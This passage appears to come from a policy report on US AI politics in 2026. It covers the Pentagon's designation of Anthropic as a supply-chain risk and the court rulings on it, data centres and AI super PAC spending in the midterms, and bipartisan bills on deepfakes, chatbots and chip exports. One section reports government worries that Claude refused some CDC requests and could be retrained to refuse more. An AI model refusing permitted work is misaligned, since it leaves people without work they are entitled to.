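The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had little disagreement with Anthropic until late 2025. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the department awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Anthropic's terms allowed military users to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could choose and attack a target by itself. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude or enforce the limits by technical means.

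In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address, and that Claude was not reliable enough to make decisions about killing. The argument about weapons could weaken as models improve, but the one about surveillance would get stronger, because a more capable model can find out more from the same data.

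On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the limits. He warned that the department would otherwise designate the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

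Amodei refused. On 27 February Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. On 3 March he formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. Congress wrote the older one in 2010 out of concern about attacks on military systems through suppliers around the world.

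### The government's argument

The administration denied wanting to do either of the things Anthropic prohibited. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to WFMD. The administration objected to letting a supplier decide. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes this case for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. Thayer argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but should not become part of military systems while keeping a "private veto" over lawful operations.

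This principle is reasonable because voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces but not the head of an AI company. Also, if each supplier added its own limits, a commander might have to check several contracts before using a system that combined their products.

The department also had practical concerns. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Anthropic, recalled that at a December 2025 meeting the company's leaders expected the department to call them for permission to make an exception to one of the limits. That could be unworkable in combat. Claude had also refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation.

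The evidence for these concerns was weaker. The CDC had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Amodei had told the department before the designation that the company did not object to the operation. Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. But the company showed that it could not access a model once the military had installed it, and the government later dropped that claim.

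The concern that Anthropic could train a new version of Claude to refuse more requests than the last is harder to dismiss. The department tests every version before using it, but tests may miss a refusal that occurs only in rare circumstances. That risk would have been a good reason to choose another supplier. The courts had to decide whether it also justified telling other companies not to use Claude in their work for the department.

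### Two designations, two rulings

Anthropic sued in both California and Washington on 9 March because Congress had required challenges under the newer law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In March Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the actions before her. But on 8 April, while the United States was fighting Iran, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation, reasoning that one company's financial losses mattered less than the military's control over its technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

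The final rulings also differed. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, points out that one government win was enough to expose contractors to legal risks. The table compares the rulings.

| | California district court, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | The older law, for national security systems | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
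| Source of the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or "subvert" a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Does the supplier need a hostile motive? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for its criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Chance to respond | Anthropic should have had one beforehand | A chance afterwards was enough, because the matter was urgent |
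| Outcome | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

The wording of the two laws explains much of the difference. In the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas found that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation under the newer law. According to myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, Katsas had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but considered them irrelevant. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusion that the older law requires something worse.

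The wording can't explain why the courts disagreed about free speech, since both had to decide why the same officials had acted. Lin relied on what the officials wrote at the time. In his memo, Michael complained that Anthropic had become "increasingly hostile" in the press, and Hegseth accused the company of arrogance. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract, which is hard to reconcile with a suspicion of sabotage.

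The D.C. Circuit majority gave more weight to the history. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that the department had kept buying from Anthropic during the years the company argued publicly for AI regulation. The break came only when contract talks failed. The refusal probably started the dispute, and the publicity may have made the response harsher. The ban on all business with military contractors is the strongest evidence of a wish to punish, because the department could have replaced Claude in its own systems without it.

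Judge Karen Henderson dissented from the D.C. Circuit's decision. She argued that "manipulate" follows "sabotage" in the law, so it should mean something similarly hostile or deceptive. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor as a supply-chain risk for enforcing a lawful restriction the government disliked. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a cloud provider that would cut off a customer for not paying would now count as such a risk.

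The judges divided only partly along party lines. President Biden nominated Lin, and Trump nominated Katsas and Neomi Rao, the other judge in the D.C. Circuit majority. But another Republican president, George H. W. Bush, nominated Henderson.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that covers every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Courts rarely grant such requests, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, considers a rehearing likely because the full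 court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the department can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it, but the ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

### Allies against the designation

Fifteen outside briefs in the D.C. Circuit supported Anthropic and one, from Thayer, supported the government. The ACLU and CDT submitted one of the fifteen with their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026). FIRE, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the libertarian Cato Institute and the technology group Chamber of Progress filed another, and they also supported the company in California with FIRE's *Brief of Amici Curiae the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression* (2026). Retired military officers, Catholic theologians and employees of OpenAI and Google also supported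 Anthropic. So did the trade groups CCIA and TechNet, although Anthropic supports AI regulation and they have opposed much of it.

These groups only had to agree that the government should not punish a company in this way, whatever their views on AI. Concerns about civil liberties unite opponents most easily when the goal is to stop an official from doing something. They would probably divide if Congress asked them to write a rule, since CCIA wants fewer duties on developers and many civil liberties groups want more.

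The dispute may also make some frontier AI rules harder to pass. Democrats who believe the administration punished Anthropic for its views have reason to want faster court review of the FRONTIER Act's power to halt a model, even if they favour strong safety rules. Republicans who expect a Democratic president to take office in 2029 might want faster review too.

Congress could settle the original argument by deciding whether the military may use AI to analyse Americans' data in bulk or to attack targets without human approval. If it prohibited those uses, "all lawful uses" would no longer include them and Anthropic would not need its own limits. If it allowed them, the company could still refuse to sell, but elected representatives would at least have made the decision, as Thayer wants. A ban on bulk analysis would need support from many of the Republicans and Democrats who voted for warrants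 in 2024, and would again have to overcome opponents from both parties.

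## Jobs, electricity and campaign money in the 2026 elections

In November 2026 Americans elected the Congress that could settle these questions. The campaign was much more about data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI models, than about surveillance or weapons. Most voters in both parties opposed having a data centre nearby, but few named AI as their main reason for choosing a candidate. Two campaign networks with opposing views on AI regulation together spent at least $117 million, but there is little evidence that their money changed many results.

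### Who gains and who pays

Oracle, Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft expected to spend more than $700 billion on American data centres in 2026 (Levy, 2026, *Here's all the ways that data center controversies have transformed the midterm*). Trump argued that any mayor or governor should want a large data centre because the jobs and taxes are "enormous". Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, an industry association, warned that communities that block projects could lose tax revenue (AP, *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections*). Critics say data centres raise power bills and create too few jobs to justify the incentives states offer (The Free Press Journal, *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*).

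Both sides can be right, because the benefits and costs of a data centre often fall on different people. The county that hosts it collects property taxes from it, but an electricity company may spread the cost of new power lines over customers in a much wider area. The profits go mostly to shareholders who live elsewhere.

Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) argues that higher electricity prices are voters' main worry about data centres. The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults that gives this claim only limited support. The survey asked people to explain their opposition in their own words, and 28% of answers mentioned damage to the environment, 15% harm to quality of life, 13% distrust of AI or the industry, and 10% utility costs. People may mention only the first reason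 they think of, so more of them probably care about bills. Even so, a law that only protected households from higher bills would not address many of the objections.

The dispute over jobs is less local. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, met young union members who feared for the careers they were just starting (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Surveys had found this worry more common among Democrats, but Mamo admitted that policymakers did not yet have strong answers. He suggested training and perhaps rules on AI-related layoffs, though he thought such rules would be hard to enforce. A company that cuts 500 jobs and buys AI software in the same bad year could honestly blame the layoffs on either the bad year or the software.

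### Proposals from both parties

The table lists some of the main proposals on jobs and data centres, apart from the rival bills in Congress on household power costs.

| Proposal | Who proposed it | Party |
|---|---|---|
| Large companies and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department | Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner | Republican and Democrat |
| AI companies pay into a fund for retraining and infrastructure | Senator Mark Kelly | Democrat |
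| The Labor Department uses existing money to retrain workers who lose jobs to AI | Trump administration | Republican |
| National pause on building AI data centres | Senator Bernie Sanders | Independent who sits with the Democrats |
| State pause on building data centres | Gina Hinojosa, governor-elect of Texas | Democrat |
| No new state permits for data centres | Greg Abbott, the governor she defeated | Republican |
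| Data centres disclose their water and energy use and lose a sales tax exemption | David Crowley, governor-elect of Wisconsin | Democrat |

Layoff reporting has a sponsor from each party, perhaps because companies would only have to report the jobs they cut and could still cut them. The parties differ more on retraining. Kelly wants the industry to pay for it, while the administration would use money that Congress has already provided.

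Labour-minded Democrats and populist Republicans share a distrust of large technology companies. Fortune (2025) reported that Hawley and some other Republicans worried in 2025 that data centres would raise electricity rates, even though the Trump administration was promoting the centres. In *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025), Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies blames the unpopularity of Trump's AI policy on an adviser who, he argues, represents the technology industry. Toscano wants Trump to listen instead to workers, religious Americans and child-safety campaigners. Democrats who accuse Republicans of giving technology companies whatever they want could support much of what those groups ask for.

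Levy describes the same alliance in the countryside, where conservative ranchers and farmers have joined left-leaning environmental groups over concerns about drought, pollution and the loss of farmland. In New Mexico, where Oracle and OpenAI are building a $165 billion complex, an environmental group challenged the permits for its wells. Samantha Barncastle Salopek, a water lawyer running for county office as a Republican, said farmers and ranchers there were also worried about their water rights.

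These allies will find it easier to block a project or demand information from a company than to agree on spending. On 29 October, House progressives introduced a resolution against any bailout of AI companies (HR NEWS, 2026, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*). Many populist Republicans could accept that, but they would have more trouble with the higher taxes on AI that leading Democrats want, or with a large new agency to help workers.

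### Local votes and the exit polls

In November, voters decided 41 local measures on data centres, and the side opposing development won 40 of them, according to Mills. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or criticised data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of data centres and other projects. AP cites a longer list of 47 referendums from the consultancy Redbud, in which restrictions won 44 of the 45 where counting was complete.

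Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told Newsweek that Republican and Democratic areas hardly differed in these votes. But the places that voted were not typical of the country. A town usually votes on data centres because a developer wants to build one or residents have already organised against it.

*Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports that 23% of voters in NBC News's national exit poll called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor, for a total of 56%. Seventy-six percent opposed a new data centre in their community. Two-thirds of voters expected AI to do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit. News reports differ on whether the 56% were moved by "AI data centers" or by "AI and data centers". The difference matters for frontier AI because someone who objects to a noisy data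 centre may have no opinion on safety audits.

AI looks almost irrelevant in other polls. Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, found after the election that AI drove 1% of votes, the lowest of any issue on the list. In an October NBC poll, 3% named data centres as the country's most important issue. These results are compatible with the exit poll's 56%. The exit poll let voters call several issues major factors, while the other two polls asked for the most important one. About nine in ten voters in the exit poll called the cost of living a major factor, and about as many said the same of government corruption (CBS News, 2026), so data centres came well behind both.

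Majorities in both parties opposed local data centres, but opposition was more common among Democrats. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most opponents of a local data centre voted for Democrats, but that most Republicans opposed one too. In the August survey, 76% of Democrats, 67% of independents and 52% of Republicans were against data centres in their communities.

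It is harder to show that this opposition won votes for Democrats. Opponents made up three-quarters of the electorate and Democrats won heavily, so most opponents would probably have voted Democratic even if data centres had changed nobody's mind. The August survey provides better evidence, because opponents preferred the Democratic House candidate by 48% to 25% and still leaned towards Democrats after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. But some people who disliked Trump may have turned against data centres because he praised them, in which case that dislike would explain both their opposition and their vote.

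Evidence from campaign advertising complicates the idea of a data-centre election. Reason notes that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertisements tended to do worse than those who did not. It argues that Democrats gained little by attacking data centres because Republicans had also turned against them. Another possibility is that candidates in the hardest races used the message most.

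### Two networks and their donors

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited money on elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates. Leading the Future, the larger AI network by number of candidates, announced about $100 million in backing when it launched in August 2025. It wants light national rules that override state laws. It has one super PAC for Democrats, Think Big, and one for Republicans, American Mission. NOTUS (2026) reports that the network also has an advocacy group, Build American AI, which doesn't have to disclose its donors.

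Its largest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Each of the four had given $12.5 million by the end of 2025. Andreessen and Horowitz had each given $25 million by the election, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

Public First supports candidates who want stricter rules. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) reports that two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded it in late 2025. Its affiliate Public First Action had raised $80 million by the summer of 2026, half of it from Anthropic (Scripps News, *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, 2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions to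 a nonprofit associated with Public First on condition that none of it be spent on elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to the Public First network. Money that can't be spent on elections can still help a campaign indirectly, by paying for work that other donors would otherwise have funded.

NDTV Profit reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million on the elections and that 41 of its 48 candidates for Congress won, with two races still uncalled at the time. Public First reports spending over $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. Together the two groups' totals come to at least $117 million, but an independent tracker that Stan cites found only $79 million of AI super PAC spending on House and Senate races. Part of the difference is probably money for other offices and transfers to allied committees. For comparison, Elon Musk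 spent more than $445 million and the cryptocurrency industry's Fairshake spent $166 million.

Both networks get most of their money from people in technology and want AI to succeed. In the Illinois primaries in March, both opposed progressive Democrats who wanted relatively heavy regulation and higher taxes on the rich, according to AP's *Cryptocurrency and AI industries tested their influence in Illinois* (2026). But they took opposite sides on Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost his race. Think Big spent over $1 million to help him, and Anthropic's side spent about $1 million to stop him.

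### Alex Bores in New York

Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, ran for a Manhattan seat in the House. In the June 2026 Democratic primary, Think Big spent over $8 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) puts the spending for Bores at $19 million because it also counts other groups that favour AI safety rules. Micah Lasher won with 39% of the vote, and Bores came second.

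Leading the Future defeated its target, Bores, but the winner, Lasher, also supported AI regulation. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a pause on data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. In his victory speech, he promised not to take his cues from either AI company. Bores's defeat therefore shows little about what primary voters thought of AI regulation.

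The effect of the money is also unclear. Lasher was already the favourite and had $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which supports AI safety laws, argues that the attacks helped Bores, who had polled in single digits before they began and lost by a few thousand votes. But Public First's $15 million could also explain much of that rise.

The race had clearer effects on the donors. After OpenAI employees objected, Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the network had named, distanced himself from it in October. Adam Kovacevich, who heads the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, thinks both networks also wanted to show other politicians that Leading the Future may attack them if they write an AI law without the industry, and that Public First may pay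 to defend them if they champion one. Lasher's victory weakens that threat, since he had backed the same law and won without either network's help.

### Darline Graham in South Carolina

In South Carolina, which Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024, Republican senator Darline Graham won 46.5% of the vote and lost to Democrat Annie Andrews. Trump had chosen Graham for the race. Andrews called her "Data Center Darline" and campaigned for phone-free schools and stronger protection of children online.

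Reports of the AI industry's spending on Graham vary from $2 million to $4.8 million, mainly because they count different committees.

- American Mission, the Republican arm of Leading the Future, spent over $2 million, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.
- American Mission and Building the Future, a newer super PAC with close links to the network, together spent $4.8 million, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.
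- NDTV Profit gives more than $4.1 million for the network as a whole. It does not name the committees, and the figure may come from earlier filings.

Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, attribute the full $4.8 million to Building the Future, which spent it "through two campaign arms". This is probably the same money under another name, so the figures should not be added together.

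Carson concluded from Graham's defeat that "being pro-data center can't help you". One race is weak evidence for that, especially because the industry stepped in during the final weeks, when Graham already looked vulnerable. Donors who help struggling candidates will back many losers even if their money wins some votes. Groups with much more money also failed. According to The Straits Times' *US midterms*, a Republican fund that spent over $558 million lost its top five Senate races.

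### Scott Wiener in California

Scott Wiener, who wrote California's frontier AI law, won a House seat in San Francisco. Public First gave $3 million to a committee that supported him. His victory shows that a politician can write such a law, antagonize the industry and still get elected to Congress. But San Francisco votes so heavily Democratic that the result can't show how Republican voters would respond to the law.

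Manny Rutinel's win in Colorado is a slightly better test. Public First also supported Rutinel, who had worked on AI laws in the state legislature and made them central to his campaign for a Republican-held House seat. Even there, the national swing to the Democrats may have been enough on its own to elect him.

Both men will be able to vote on whether Congress overrides state AI laws, including ones they helped write. This may be the elections' most direct effect on frontier AI, because they know those laws in detail and have a personal reason to defend them.

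### Why win rates are a poor measure of influence

About 85% of the candidates Leading the Future backed won, compared with 59% of Public First's. These rates depend heavily on which candidates each network chose. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Sledge, writing a few days before the election, found that 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

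A network's win rate does not measure how much its money changed the results. If a network backs 40 candidates who are certain to win and 8 who have an even chance, it can expect 44 winners, or 92%, even if its money has no effect. Suppose another network backs 17 candidates who would each have a 30% chance without its help. About five would normally win. If ten win, the network may have doubled the number, but its win rate is only 59%.

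The swing to the Democrats also affected both networks' results. Trump's approval rating was 38% in early exit polls, and a president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections. Most Republicans backed by either network in the closest races lost. American Mission spent over $500,000 each on Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, who both lost. Public First did better with Democrats than with Republicans. If the country had swung toward the Republicans, commentators might have drawn the opposite lesson from the same advertisements.

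Many of those advertisements hardly mentioned AI. In Illinois, groups with AI and cryptocurrency money mostly promised to fight Trump and support liberal policies. In Texas, American Mission called the Republican Chris Gober a "Trump conservative" and referred only to American technology investment and the race with China. These messages may win votes, but voters who respond to them have not endorsed light regulation.

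The winners also do not necessarily agree with their backers. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Florida advertisements for Byron Donalds, now governor-elect, who later supported state AI rules that its donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's main beneficiaries, wants federal guardrails. The money may still get donors a meeting when a bill is under discussion, which election results would not show.

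A lobby also needs fewer allies in Congress to block legislation than to pass it. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. The network could therefore lose many races and still protect its donors. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to fear angry voters more than the industry's money. He is more likely to be right about data centres, which voters see and pay for, than about the details of a safety audit.

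### Did the campaign tie AI more closely to party?

Democrats talked about data centres more than Republicans did. Campaigns spent over $380 million on television advertisements that mentioned them, and Democrats outspent Republicans by more than three to one, according to AP. Trump kept defending the industry and said that people who wanted to live in "squalor" should turn data centres down. After the election, Greg Casar, who chairs the House progressives, called for the new majority to protect Americans from "AI billionaires", and Senator Ed Markey promised a flood of subpoenas. A voter who followed only these leaders would have a clear idea of where each party stood.

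Other Republicans gave the opposite cue. *The GOP's Data Center Panic* (Elliott, 2026) describes Republicans in Texas, Michigan and Florida rushing to join the backlash. Abbott called Texas the "epicenter of AI development" in 2025 and then announced a halt to new permits. In Wisconsin, the Republican candidate for governor pushed the Democrat, Crowley, towards a harder line. Data Center Watch, which tracks opposition to these projects, found that 32 of the 34 winners in races for governor, including Republicans, supported stronger regulation or restrictions.

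The campaign therefore seems to have tied data centres to Trump more than to his party. Republican voters had opposed them despite his support, and many Republican candidates followed. Abbott's defeat may discourage others from changing sides late, because Hinojosa attacked his permit halt as a pause in name only. But Republicans could also decide that he should have changed sides sooner. Truthout's *The GOP Wasn’t the Only Midterms Loser* (2026) quotes a Republican campaign memo that called data centres "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck", meaning Jon Husted, the Ohio senator who lost to Sherrod Brown.

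None of this required candidates to take a position on frontier AI. A Republican senator can vote to protect households from higher power bills, tell voters that he stood up to the industry and still oppose audits of the most capable models. Many Democrats could do the same. *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats' midterm victory* (Edwards-Levy, 2026) reports that the party won with a coalition that opposed Trump but was divided on the issues. Mamo, who helped Democrats campaign, doesn't want to ban data centres nationally, because some parts of the country need the investment.

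## Federal measures that won support from both parties

Congress agreed on some AI measures in 2025 and 2026. By early December 2026, a law against sexual deepfakes was in force, a bill that would make data centres pay for power lines was on its way to the president, and limits on chip sales to China were close to passing. Several bills on children and chatbots had cleared Senate committees with no votes against. None of these measures sets safety rules for American developers of frontier AI.

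### A law against sexual deepfakes

The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic fakes. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), the maximum prison sentence is two years if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. Platforms that host users' content must remove an image, and any known copies, within 48 hours of a valid request. Ted Cruz and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced the bill. The Senate passed it unanimously in February 2025, the House passed it 409–2 in April, and Trump signed it in May.

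The harm that the TAKE IT DOWN Act addresses was easy to understand, and victims could describe it themselves. One of them, Elliston Berry, was 14 when a boy at her school used AI to make fake images of her. The law punishes people who publish such images and requires fairly little of platforms. It places no new duties on companies that build image generators. More than 120 organisations supported the act, including Meta, Google, TikTok and the US Chamber of Commerce, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *TAKE IT DOWN Act Passes the House, Heads to President Trump’s Desk*.

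Thirty states already had laws that explicitly covered sexual deepfakes. The sponsors made a version of the patchwork argument, complaining that penalties differed between states and that prosecutors enforced the laws unevenly. But their bill added a federal crime without overriding the state laws, so state officials had no reason to oppose it.

The main objections concerned civil liberties. Privacy Daily's *House Passes Take It Down Act on Near-Unanimous Vote Despite Privacy Concerns* (2025) reports that advocates of encryption opposed the bill on privacy grounds. Other critics feared that platforms would take down lawful images, since the person who posted an image has no right to challenge its removal. Platforms can be penalized for leaving up an unlawful image but are not liable for removing a lawful one in good faith, which gives them good reason to remove anything doubtful. These objections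 changed few votes, perhaps because few members wanted to appear to defend the images.

The Senate had also passed the bill unanimously in the previous Congress, but Republican leaders in the House never brought it to a vote, so the bill's contents can't fully explain its success in 2025. Deseret News (2025) gives much of the credit for the change to Trump and to Melania Trump, who had made the bill a focus of her work as first lady. The sponsors also had more time in 2025, because most of the two-year Congress was still ahead of them.

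The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began enforcing the Take It Down Act's removal duty on 19 May 2026, after writing to 15 large companies to remind them of it. By July the FTC had warned several unnamed platforms about possible violations, according to National Law Review's *The Take It Down Act Takes Effect* (2026).

### Children and chatbots

In 2026, two Senate committees approved bills on children's use of chatbots. The GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to check users' ages. The CHATBOT Act, from Cruz and the Hawaii Democrat Brian Schatz, would leave more of the decision to parents. Companies would have to offer family accounts that let parents oversee their children's use, get a parent's consent before a teenager joins, and set the strictest protections by default. They would also have to make reasonable efforts to keep chatbots from showing minors obscene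 material or helping with suicide, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*.

The GUARD Act passed the Judiciary Committee 22–0 in April after its sponsors narrowed it. Newsmax's *Senate Panel Advances Bill on AI Chatbots for Kids* (2026) reports that an earlier draft would have required age checks for AI systems in general and made it a crime to offer a chatbot that might have sexual conversations with minors. The new version required age checks only for companion chatbots and softened the criminal provision, but raised the maximum fine to $250,000 per offence. A unanimous committee vote can include members who have reservations but want to keep a bill moving. The Democrat Alex Padilla was concerned about the security of the data that age checks would collect, and Cruz, who had just introduced his rival bill, thought this one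 needed more work.

The CHATBOT Act went to the full Senate on 5 August, after the Commerce Committee approved it by voice vote. Committee staff had shown the text to AI companies and wanted a law that courts would not strike down on free-speech grounds, according to Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts*. The committee also approved Democrat Ed Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act. The original bill required the FTC to decide how long chatbots could use what minors tell them, but the committee replaced that power with a default limit of 30 days, which parents could extend, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Commerce Advances Kids’ Online Safety Bills* (2026). A fixed limit gives officials less discretion, which may have made the bill easier for Republicans to accept.

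Child-safety bills do not always win support from both parties. At the same meeting, the Senate Commerce Committee split 15–13 along party lines on the SCREEN Act, which would make pornography websites block minors, according to the committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*. The committee will have to vote again because too few senators attended in person. Age checks alone are unlikely to explain the split, since every Democrat on the Judiciary Committee had voted for them in the GUARD Act, and a bill similar to the SCREEN Act had passed the House with support from both parties.

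The House and Senate can disagree even on measures that both parties support. The Kids Online Safety Act, which mostly concerns social media, passed the Senate 91–3 in 2024 but stalled in the House. In 2026 the House passed its own version, which the Senate sponsor, Marsha Blackburn, called "toothless". The Senate version cleared committee unanimously in August, but the chambers still had to settle their differences (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*).

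### The House AI Task Force and its package

The Bipartisan House AI Task Force had 24 members from 20 committees. Its 2024 report contained 66 findings and 89 recommendations in 14 areas. In April 2026 its co-chairs, Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte, put many of the recommendations into the American Leadership in AI Act, which combines more than 20 proposals from both parties, according to MeriTalk.

Most of the package directs or funds public bodies. It would improve the testing of AI systems, pay for research facilities, update how federal agencies buy AI, expand AI education and study the effects on jobs. It also includes tougher measures against crimes committed with AI. Taxpayers would bear most of the cost. The sponsors did not include the fight over state AI laws among the package's aims.

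The package went to seven House committees and had no deadline, which made it harder to pass than a bill like this should be. It could stall without any opposition if House leaders gave the time to something else, and they had little reason to hurry a bill made up mostly of studies and funding.

### Chip sales to China

Many Republicans and Democrats want to keep the best American AI chips out of China. The strongest opposition has come from Nvidia, the leading maker of those chips, and from the Trump White House. In October 2025 the Senate passed the GAIN AI Act, from Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Elizabeth Warren, as part of its annual defence bill. The act would have given American buyers priority for advanced chips. Negotiators dropped the act from the final bill after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support.

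In 2026 lawmakers tried again with three bills:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and others of similar power, to China. It also aims to stop Chinese firms from using such chips remotely in data centres abroad.
- The Chip Security Act would require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips that companies send overseas.
- The MATCH Act would further restrict sales of the machines that make chips.

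On 3 December the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, agreed to put all three in the final defence bill. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that Scott was the last lawmaker who needed to approve them. Negotiators had not yet released the text. Eastland reports that the sales ban would last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe it as permanent.

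Republicans had argued over the AI OVERWATCH Act all year. Its first version would have given Congress 30 days to block certain export licences by passing a joint resolution. Its Republican author, Brian Mast, clashed with Trump's adviser David Sacks, and the activist Laura Loomer attacked the bill for taking power from the president, according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026). Even so, Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* reports that Mast's committee approved it 42–2 in January. Loomer's fear was probably exaggerated, because a joint resolution normally needs the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

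The new ban may cost Nvidia less than it appears. The company had already told investors to expect no revenue from China, and Trump had repeatedly opposed selling Blackwell chips there, so this part of the bill mostly turns existing policy into law. The MATCH Act could be more costly for ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-making machines that expected about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China. The act's sponsors agreed to let companies keep servicing restricted machines in China if they get American permission. Much of the cost falls on foreign firms, whose employees don't vote in American elections. The bills also avoid the dispute over state powers, because export controls are a federal matter.

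A former congressman argues in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that the bills will help Chinese chipmakers. In 1998 he voted to treat commercial satellites as munitions, and foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts. He also notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. The satellite example is a fair warning, but the Huawei figures don't show how much export controls contributed to its growth, since demand for AI chips was rising and China wanted its own suppliers anyway.

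In July the House passed its version of the defence bill largely along party lines, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*, and Senate Democrats refused to begin debate on the Senate version. But Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. A vote on the final package will be weak evidence of who supports the chip limits, because members will also be voting on military pay and weapons.

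### A trade over data centres

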